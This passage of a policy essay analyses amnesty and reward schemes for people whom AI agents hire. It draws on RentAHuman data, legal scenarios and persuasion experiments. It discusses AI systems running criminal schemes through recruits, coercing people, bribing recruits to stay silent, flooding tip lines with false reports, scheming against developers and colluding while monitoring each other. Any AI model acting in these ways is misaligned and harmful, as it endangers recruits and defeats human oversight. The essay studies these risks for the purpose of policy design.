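- They owe little loyalty to the people they would expose. The evidence is the small number of informants from the 'Ndrangheta and the effect of team earnings in the experiment by Butler and colleagues.
- If they took part, they already fear prosecution. Mafiosi seldom talked before an investigation, and lawyers say the same of most American cartel members.

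## What differs when the conspirators are people recruited by an AI

The evidence on when insiders talk comes from people who conspired with or worked for other people, so conclusions about how an AI's recruits would respond to amnesty or money remain inferences. A recruit here is anyone who carries out tasks for an AI system's scheme, whether or not they know what the scheme is. Researchers have started to measure how AI systems hire people and how well these systems persuade them.

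### Hiring by software

AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can already hire people. On the website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, an agent can post a task, choose among the people who apply, and pay for the work. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* reports more than 787,000 profiles and suggests hiring someone to inspect a storefront or collect a package. However, when WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour, no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

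Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on February 20, 2026. About a third (99) came through programmatic channels, which let software post tasks without using the web page. Two coders read every task separately and identified six classes of abuse: opening fraudulent accounts, impersonating someone professionally, scouting places or checking facts about them, inflating social media followings, getting around login codes, and cheating referral schemes. One poster offered $60 an hour for somebody to take another person's job interviews and attend the daily team meetings afterwards. The median price across all tasks was $25 per worker, and a typical social media task paid $1.

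Those figures are weaker evidence about AI than they appear, because people and agents can both post through either a programmatic channel or the web page. Some accounts looked automated, including one that posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. But Mehta and Deshkumar can't rule out that people ran them, and their direct evidence of abuse concerns people using the site for fraud.

The definition of a security risk is also broad. It includes a request for someone to meet a man called David at a door in Barcelona, at exactly 19:30, with a cold Pepsi. The totals are rough, since the six classes contain about 35 tasks but a later test of screening rules lists 51 abusive ones. Posters had filled fewer than 3% of the places they offered, so nobody had been formally hired for most of these requests.

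In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) asks who would be guilty if an AI agent organized a crime through hired workers. In one of his invented cases, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and it builds a pyramid scheme. The agent hires people online to register the company and run the meetings, and they may not know that the business is illegal.

English law calls someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime an innocent agent. Krook illustrates this with an old case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and passed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not. In all five of Krook's scenarios, the recruit's guilt depends on what the recruit knew. A person who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may still be guilty, through what lawyers call wilful ignorance.

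Mehta and Deshkumar recorded small frauds and odd errands, and Krook's scenarios are hypothetical, so neither work documents an AI system seeking power. Together they show that the means of recruitment exist and that a recruit's legal position could vary widely.

### What amnesty, money and information offer

An unwitting recruit has committed no crime, so an amnesty has no penalty to remove. Rewards also do little, because people can't sell information they don't know they have. It is more useful to tell people what suspicious work looks like and where to report it.

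Information also changes the recruit's legal position. Someone who recognizes a task from a public warning can't innocently carry on with it, and because they then risk a penalty, amnesty becomes valuable to them. Krook would go further and make recruits strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they meant no harm. That might make people more careful about the work they accept. It would also give a recruit who discovers the truth too late a reason to hide it, unless an amnesty came with the new liability.

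A paid recruit who knows about the crime most resembles a junior member of a cartel. The recruit has income to lose and a penalty to fear, so amnesty and money should both help. Information matters less, though the recruit must still know about the offer and believe it. But as with the Mafia, a promise of leniency also makes the job less risky to accept.

The recruits hardest to reach may be those who believe the scheme is right. Amnesty and money make reporting easier, but these recruits stay silent out of conviction. Several Mafia bosses refused to cooperate even under multiple life sentences. Facts might be more effective, especially proof that the AI had lied about the purpose of the work.

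In at least one case, software has strengthened a dangerous belief. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later found him carrying a crossbow and arrested him. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he went ahead. Chail had come up with the plan himself, so the chatbot encouraged him rather than recruited him, but he evidently cared about its approval.

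A recruit who has been coerced already wants to get out. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair, and a real incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Amnesty matters to people who have broken the law under such a threat, but a reward does little to make up for a lack of safety. Many would most want to know whether anyone could stop the threat from being carried out.

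People can move between these positions. A worker might start out unaware of the conspiracy, become suspicious after several strange errands, and continue because the pay is good. Reporting may be easiest when the worker first becomes suspicious, because they know enough to be useful and have done little that deserves punishment.

### When reporting pays

The paid and knowing recruit is the easiest to describe with a formula. If amnesty is on offer, this recruit gains by reporting when:

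b(R + pS) > W + rL

Here b is the chance that the authority believes the report, R is the reward, p is the chance of being caught otherwise, S is the penalty, and W is the pay the recruit gives up. The last term, rL, is the expected loss from retaliation, where r is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss if it happens. The reward and the avoided penalty are both multiplied by b because the recruit gets neither if the authority doesn't believe the report. Unlike the earlier condition for insiders, this one leaves out conscience and loyalty.

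In an invented example, a recruit who reports would give up $5,000 in pay, expects retaliation to cost $10,000, faces a $200,000 penalty (counting prison as money) and has an even chance of being believed. The lost pay and retaliation total $15,000, so the reward and the avoided penalty together have to exceed $30,000 before the recruit expects to gain by reporting.

If the recruit has only a 2% chance of being caught, amnesty is worth $4,000 and the reward must exceed $26,000. If 19 fellow recruits each have an independent 5% chance of exposing this person, the chance that at least one does is 62%. Combining this with the original 2% risk brings p to about 63%. The expected penalty is then about $126,000, so amnesty alone is enough.

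With these figures, amnesty alone is enough once p exceeds 15%, which three such partners would achieve, so 19 aren't needed. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Recruit's situation | Changed figure | Reward needed on top of amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| Knows no partners | None | $26,000 |
| Three partners could expose the recruit | p = 0.16 | None |
| Nineteen partners could expose the recruit | p = 0.63 | None |
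| Holds a steady job instead of doing odd tasks | W = $40,000 | $96,000 |
| Has weak evidence | b = 0.1 | $146,000 |
| Faces a serious threat | rL = $80,000 | $166,000 |

The last row applies to a coerced recruit. Protection that cut the expected harm from $80,000 back to $10,000 would encourage reporting as much as an extra $140,000 in reward, and would probably cost less.

If recruits had no amnesty and a believed report also led to the recruit's own conviction, the reward in the top row would have to rise from $26,000 to $226,000. Accomplices who report under the False Claims Act face the same problem.

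Recruits who know of no partners don't have to worry that a partner will report first, and that worry created much of the pressure to report in the cartel calculation. Unlike a firm that undercuts its cartel, a recruit who reports an AI also gains no sales. As in Harrington's model, amnesty alone therefore works only if recruits could be caught some other way, so investigators' own ability to find the scheme matters more for isolated recruits than for a working cartel.

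An isolated recruit still faces some risk from recruits they don't know. A recruit who reports can't name someone they have never heard of, but they can lead investigators to the account that hired them both. Suppose there are 19 unseen recruits, each with a 5% chance of reporting, and a 20% chance that a report by any of them leads investigators to the recruit in question. Then p is about 14%, and a reward of under $2,000 is enough. But the recruit has to realize that the others exist, because people act on the risk they perceive.

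An investigation could have a much larger effect. If the authorities obtained the hiring site's records and a recruit's estimate of the chance of being caught rose to 50%, amnesty would be enough to make the recruit confess, even with no partners. Recruits might well wait for an investigation before confessing, as most American cartel members seem to.

### Loyalty and evidence

One reason for optimism is that few people are likely to feel much loyalty to an AI that hired them for an errand. Many will also have no teammates, so they won't develop the loyalty that even brief teamwork created in the experiment by Butler and colleagues. Recruits will also know that reporting the AI can't send it to prison, though a report may still expose a person who gave the AI its orders.

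AI employers can also be irritating. An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to the AI company Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. The Decoder reported that Rogers wrote that the messages gave him "the ick."

Some workers will have a better reason for resentment because they were never paid. In the RentAHuman study, one of the two researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as the poster asked, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 tasks that posters had marked as completed, 35 showed no accepted worker, which suggests that such nonpayment may be common. A cheated worker gives up no pay by reporting and may hold a grudge, as some of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker did.

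Recruits may also hold good evidence without having tried to collect any. RentAHuman asks workers to send proof of each task and holds their payment in escrow until the client approves the work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* reports, based on a check of the payment page, that money moves by ordinary cards and bank transfers. A recruit's instructions, proof and payment could therefore all leave records, and a report backed by those records is easier to believe than one person's word.

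The AI's messages to a worker might prove things that no other evidence can. Krook imagines an agent telling a worker that it had decided to ask for something other than what its user had ordered. If the user and the original instructions have both disappeared, the worker's copy of that message could be the only proof that the AI acted on its own.

However, good records of a small errand don't necessarily reveal a crime. A cartel manager knows what the meetings are for, but a recruit may be able to prove only that someone paid $10 for a photograph. JURIST's commentator worries about workers who each see one harmless-looking piece of a larger plan. Workers on RentAHuman may not know they work for an AI. The site's own data labeled 300 of the 303 posters "human," including all 99 that used programmatic channels.

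Asking workers to report anything strange would produce many false alarms. Suppose one strange task in 1,000 serves a dangerous scheme, and workers report half of the dangerous tasks and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 strange tasks, the authority would get 50 real warnings and about 5,000 false ones. Staff would have reason to doubt any single report, which lowers b for honest recruits too. Several reports about the same account would be more convincing, so an unwitting recruit's small piece of evidence may be useful mainly when combined with others.

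Some people may come to feel loyal to an AI. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna hired the staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna spent months giving an employee warnings and extra training before recommending dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. The experiment was lawful, but it suggests that someone who works for a patient AI manager for a long time could feel grateful to it and also not want to lose the wage.

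A recruit who wants to talk may still fear becoming the scapegoat. Krook points out that if nobody can identify the AI's user, the recruit may be the only person the police can identify, and they may have a strong incentive to hold the recruit responsible. An uncertain promise of leniency would probably not overcome this fear, just as discretionary leniency did not persuade most cartel members to come forward.

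### Talking a recruit out of reporting

A recruit who is thinking of confessing may hear objections from an AI system that argues better than most people and can answer at any hour, rather than from a nervous partner, as a cartel member might.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, the AI systems moved opinion about 13 points further, elite debaters about 8, and professional canvassers about 7. The debaters were less persuasive than the AI systems even though they had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

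Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

Much of the advantage seems to come from the amount of information an AI can supply. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A recruit who asks an AI whether the work is legal could therefore receive a long, convincing and wrong answer.

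Arguments of this kind would work by changing the recruit's estimates of the terms in the formula. If they lowered the isolated recruit's estimate of the chance of being believed from 50% to 30%, the reward needed would rise from $26,000 to $46,000. The recruit with 19 partners would be much harder to dissuade, because amnesty alone would still be enough until that estimate fell below about 12%.

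The experiments don't show how well an AI could keep someone quiet about a crime. Participants risked nothing by agreeing with a policy in an online survey, and their donations came out of a £1 bonus. A person facing prison has more reason to seek other advice, and a friend or lawyer may point out what the AI left out. On the other hand, an AI recruiter would only have to persuade a frightened person to put off reporting the crime, which wouldn't require a dramatic change in their views.

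The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A recruit whom an AI has talked out of reporting may therefore reconsider once the conversations stop. But these participants were no longer talking to the AI, while a recruit who still works for one hears from it with every new task.

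The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). This modest difference is another reason to give recruits plain information early, before the AI that hired them becomes their main source of advice about whether to report it.

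## What an amnesty and reward scheme for AI recruits would need

No known law or published proposal offers amnesty or a reward to people who report an AI system that recruited them. The closest proposals are meant for others. Beri and Baker want an office for insiders at AI companies. Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes very large fines for reckless AI development, would give the money to the first person to expose a violation. *model amnesty project* proposes pardoning the AI itself if it agrees to obey the law and cooperate. Anyone designing a scheme for recruits would therefore have to infer its rules from how accomplices and witnesses behave in cartel, fraud and Mafia cases.

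### Who can promise immunity, and for what

Few companies applied to the American cartel program until immunity became automatic for those that met the conditions. Automatic immunity probably matters even more to AI recruits, because a person hired online for an errand is less able than a company to predict how a prosecutor will use discretion. Only the state can promise not to prosecute. A hiring site or an AI developer can't, though the developer could agree not to sue.

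A promise from one prosecutor may not be enough either. An American federal prosecutor's promise does not normally bind the states, and an AI could hire people in several countries for the same scheme. Even a small gap in the promise can be costly. In the earlier example, amnesty alone was just enough to persuade a recruit who knew three partners. If a state prosecutor could still impose a tenth of the $200,000 penalty, a report that was believed would cost the recruit $20,000, and the reward needed would rise from nothing to about $18,000. The safest arrangement is a single amnesty application that every relevant prosecutor has agreed in advance to honor.

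The amnesty would also have to cover what recruits did before they came forward, because many existing protections cover only the reporting. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends immunity from criminal and civil liability for protected disclosures. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has since 2016 given similar immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. Neither immunity would protect a recruit who opened a bank account in a false name, because the recruit's legal risk comes from opening the account.

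Full immunity for opening accounts, moving money and delivering equipment would cover many of the people likely to hold records. Violence is harder to handle, because pardoning someone who hurt a person on an AI's instructions would be unjust to the victim, but offering nothing would discourage a witness to the worst part of the scheme from coming forward. Italy offers cooperating mafiosi a shorter sentence instead of full release, which looks like a reasonable model here. The amnesty should also cover less for anyone who works out what is going on and keeps taking the money. Otherwise, recruits could stay in until the pay ran out and then confess. A ringleader exclusion would apply mainly to a person who had started the AI on the scheme.

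### Later reporters and proof

A strict first-in rule could backfire with recruits who don't know one another. The isolated recruit in the earlier example has a 2% chance of being caught by staying silent, so the expected penalty is $4,000. If this person thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody else has already reported, confessing under the rule carries an expected penalty of up to $20,000. A company's lawyers can ask the Antitrust Division whether leniency is still available before they reveal anything, but few recruits will have lawyers.

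Investigators also need more than one report, because each recruit may hold only a small piece of the evidence. It therefore seems better to give immunity to everyone who comes forward before investigators contact them, and to use the reward to encourage speed. The first useful report could earn the most, and later reports that add new evidence could earn less. This would remove some of the distrust between conspirators that makes cartel leniency work, but recruits who have never heard of one another have little of that distrust anyway.

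The scheme would need rules on what counts as proof. Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty* offered the public money for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions and paid for nine. The low success rate suggests that a public call for evidence requires a lot of sorting, though most of those contributors presumably had no crime to report. Reproducibility is also the wrong standard for recruits, who can't make the AI repeat its offer. Original messages, account names and payment records would be more useful because investigators can compare them with records from hiring sites and banks.

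Current reward programs also depend on legal action against a defendant, and if an AI acted without orders, there may be nobody to charge. The SEC pays only if sanctions exceed $1 million, and a qui tam relator is paid only if there is a recovery. The Department of Justice dropped the requirement for a large fine or forfeiture in its October 2026 fraud program, but the information must still lead to criminal charges.

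A scheme for recruits could instead pay when a technical agency confirms that an AI system ran the operation, or when a report lets investigators close an account, recover equipment or warn a target. Recruits should not have to prove that their employer was an AI, because many won't know and the agency can more easily find out. Ganz and Koch argue that any office receiving such reports needs its own AI expertise or ready access to it.

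### Fast payment and an offer people hear about

The same fraud program is the best existing model for speed, because it pays once prosecutors bring charges. Its maximum of $30,000 would cover the $26,000 that the isolated recruit needed in the earlier example, but not the $96,000 needed by the recruit with a steady job. Although the recruits' figures are invented, they suggest that a modest payment could work for people doing odd tasks and fail for long-term employees.

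The program's launch also showed how easily officials can make a promise unclear. President Trump said that whistleblowers would get 1% of the fraud they reported, even if it came to $100 billion, and that he would decide who deserved the money. The official website capped rewards at $30,000. *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Trump, when asked about the difference, said there was no limit. One percent of $100 billion is $1 billion, 40 times the size of the $25 million program described in *Trump announces $25M federal fraud whistleblower program* (Superville, 2026). A tipster who hears both versions can't know what a report is worth, and a frightened recruit might reasonably assume the worst.

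A recruit could receive a few hundred dollars once investigators had matched the recruit's records with a bank's or a hiring site's, and the rest of the reward when the agency confirmed the scheme. The first payment would show that somebody had read the report. Ganz and Koch think the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen, and recommend deadlines like those in the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months.

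Recruits who don't know they are part of a conspiracy won't look for an amnesty or reward, so the offer would have to reach them through something the AI doesn't control, such as the hiring site's page for accepting a task or the payment company's receipt. A short notice there could list warning signs and link to a reporting form. The warning signs would have to be specific to limit false alarms.

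In a more powerful version, the hiring site could respond to the first credible report by writing on the same day to everyone who had worked for the suspect account, explaining the concern and giving them 30 days to claim amnesty. Each recruit would learn that others existed and that investigators had the records, neither of which an isolated recruit would know. American investigators produce a similar effect when they serve subpoenas on every suspected cartel member at once. But the AI would probably learn of the investigation too, so investigators would want to copy its records and freeze its accounts first.

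### Who pays when there is nothing to seize

Most bounties come out of the money recovered from the wrongdoer. As Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains, SEC awards are a share of the money collected, and a Justice Department program for reporting corporate crime pays out of the resulting forfeiture. An AI has no legal property, and any money it controls may be stolen or out of reach. If nothing can be collected, even a thirty percent share would not persuade anyone to come forward.

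A public fund is the simplest replacement. A fund of $25 million could pay 833 rewards of $30,000, and the government could add to it if the number of real reports justified the cost. Checking reports might cost more than the rewards. In the earlier example, 100,000 strange tasks produced 50 real warnings and about 5,000 false ones. Rewards of $30,000 for the real warnings would cost $1.5 million. If checking each report took $500 of staff time, checking them all would cost about $2.5 million.

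The developer of the AI is the other obvious payer, since it profits from the system and can do the most to make it safe. But investigators may not know who built the AI, or it may be a copy of a freely available model running on someone else's computers. A developer that has to pay for every confirmed report also has a reason to dispute the reports. Extinction Bounties proposes something like compulsory insurance, in which insurers pay the fines that fund the bounties and therefore monitor the companies they cover. A levy on all large developers would be easier to collect and would give no single company a reason to fight a particular claim, but it would do less to punish a careless developer. A public fund seems the safest way to guarantee payment, and the government could then try to recover the cost from a developer found to be at fault.

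### What current law covers

Laws on AI whistleblowing protect insiders from their employers. California already bars employers from retaliating against workers who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company, and LawAI regards this as the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, also protects workers who report some dangers that break no law, but the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Late amendments also narrowed who is eligible for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

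The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, has a lower threshold. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act includes its own version of these protections. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Grassley's bill in mid-October.

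Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors but would probably leave out researchers at outside organizations that test a company's models. If it doesn't protect testers whom a company has invited in, it is very unlikely to protect a stranger whom an AI hired online. The remedies would also be of little use to that stranger, because they include getting the job back and double back pay, which would be only $50 for a $25 errand.

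| Law or bill | Position in late 2026 | People covered | Reward for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Employees in California | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Some AI company staff | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in mid-October | Current and former employees, and contractors | None |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | In force | People who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and volunteers | None |

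The EU's whistleblower rules come closest to covering a recruit, because a self-employed person doing errands might count as having learned of a breach through work. The rules protect people from retaliation for reporting a breach, but do not pardon them for taking part in it.

Some recruits could qualify for an existing reward because the AI happened to commit a crime that the reward covers. If it defrauded a federal health program, for example, an unwitting courier might be able to claim a reward from the new fraud program. A courier who knew about the fraud probably could not, since the program excludes anyone who actively participated. The Justice Department's corporate whistleblower program also separates rewards from leniency, though a recruit who was paid and knew about the crime may need both.

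### Staged schemes, hush money and false tips

Rewards could attract people who join a scheme in order to report it. Students in the Stockholm and Rome experiments joined cartels to report them, and customers benefited. A person who takes a suspicious job and reports it the same day does little harm and may be useful. Extinction Bounties similarly argues that when offenders turn themselves in to collect a reward, society often prefers the early confession.

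Someone could also stage the whole scheme, which is more worrying. Two friends could instruct an AI agent to hire one of them for something that looks sinister, then report it and split the reward. Under the False Claims Act this would lose money, because the defendant pays far more than the informer receives. Rewards paid from a public fund lack that safeguard. If staging the scheme cost $500, the reward was $26,000 and the penalty for fraud was $200,000, the friends would expect to profit unless their chance of being caught was above about 11%. The agency would therefore need to trace who started the AI before paying the full reward, and it should refuse to pay for a scheme that never threatened anyone.

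An AI with money could also pay recruits to keep quiet. *The Catches*, from Extinction Bounties, describes a similar danger, in which a bounty hunter finds a lab secretly training a dangerous model and negotiates with the lab instead of reporting it. A small bribe can be enough, because it is certain and a reward is not. Suppose the authority offers the isolated recruit $30,000. If the recruit has an even chance of being believed, the expected gain from reporting is only $2,000 after allowing for lost pay and retaliation, so an AI could buy the recruit's silence for slightly more than that.

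Raising the chance that a recruit is believed may work better than raising the reward. If that chance were 90%, the recruit would expect to gain $15,600, and keeping 20 such people quiet would cost the AI over $300,000. The AI might also have to pay them repeatedly, since each could come back and ask for more. The amnesty should cover accepting hush money, so that a recruit who has taken it can still come forward later.

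Some tips will be false, and both people and AIs could send them. An AI agent working on an unrelated task might, for example, submit a false murder tip to a police website. Officers could waste time on it and might not learn for months that an AI sent it.

An AI that wanted to protect its scheme could do this deliberately and on a much larger scale. If it added 45,000 invented reports to the 5,050 in the earlier example, the share of real warnings would fall from about one in 100 to one in 1,000. It could also use forged messages to accuse innocent people or to claim that a recruit had made everything up.

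Criminal penalties for lying, which Buccirossi and colleagues recommend alongside large bounties, would deter people but probably not an AI, which can't serve a prison sentence. Better filters would help, but a filter that rejects anything that seems machine-written would also reject a report from a frightened recruit who had asked a chatbot to help write it. Checking who sent a tip would be safer than judging how it reads. A lawyer or an independent office could confirm that a real person was making each claim without naming that person to investigators, much as the SEC accepts anonymous tips through lawyers. Before acting on a tip, investigators should also have at least one record that came from neither the recruit nor the AI. Developers could log what their systems submit to public bodies and report mistakes within days.

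### Paying AI systems to inform

Several proposals would apply the same logic to the AI itself. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly has goals its developers didn't intend but has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI can expect a more capable model to replace it soon, so it has little to lose by making a deal. It is a little like a firm in a cartel that is about to collapse. In return for payment, the AI might reveal its own goals, stop sabotaging safety research, or disclose security flaws and the signals that AI systems use to collude.

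The payment would be a donation to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. An AI that cares as much about the future as the present might not mind this delay, which would be hard to accept for a human recruit who needs money soon.

Redwood Research identifies the credibility of human promises as the central obstacle, and it is a bigger one for an AI than for a human recruit. A human recruit can hire a lawyer, keep a signed agreement and go to court. An AI is not a legal person and can't enforce a contract. By default it also forgets the negotiation, while the people it negotiated with remember everything it revealed. If it knows that developers sometimes teach models false facts, it could mistake a real offer for a test. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that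 AI systems should have the right to make contracts, partly to reduce the risk of conflict with humans. Without that right, the AI has to rely on the foundation's trustees and on people's record of keeping similar promises.

In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) tried to begin such a record by offering 14 models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment. They ran each model five times, and only two models reported any. Gemini 2.0 Flash said people could prompt it to produce biased content, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave five reports of problems such as making up facts and producing propaganda. The researchers judged the problems relatively minor and split the money equally among the six reports, about $17 each. They donated Gemini 2.5 Pro's share to AI safety research, as it had asked, and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash for bias at its request.

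The experiment showed that people can make and keep a small promise to a model. It is weak evidence that paying models gets them to reveal secrets, because they described mostly familiar faults and nobody knows whether any of them were hiding something worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro also pointed out that a reward for compelling evidence gave it a reason to make its flaws sound more important. Human informers have the same incentive to exaggerate, but an AI can produce convincing confessions much faster.

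Cartel leniency could in principle work on groups of AI agents, for example when one model is supposed to monitor another and lets its misconduct pass. But leniency starts a race to report only if members might choose differently, and two copies of the same model may expect to make the same choice. In the worked example, two partners who always acted alike would each get 1,067 by staying loyal and 638 by reporting, so they would stay loyal despite the offer of leniency. Authorities would therefore have a better chance with models from different developers, which have more reason to be unsure of one another.

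Human recruits now have little reason to fear that the AI employing them will confess first, but they would have more if it could bargain for leniency. It might then hand over every instruction it had sent and every proof of work it had received. In the earlier example, amnesty alone was enough to make a recruit report once the chance of exposure passed 15%, so even a fairly small chance that the AI would confess could persuade the recruit to report it first.
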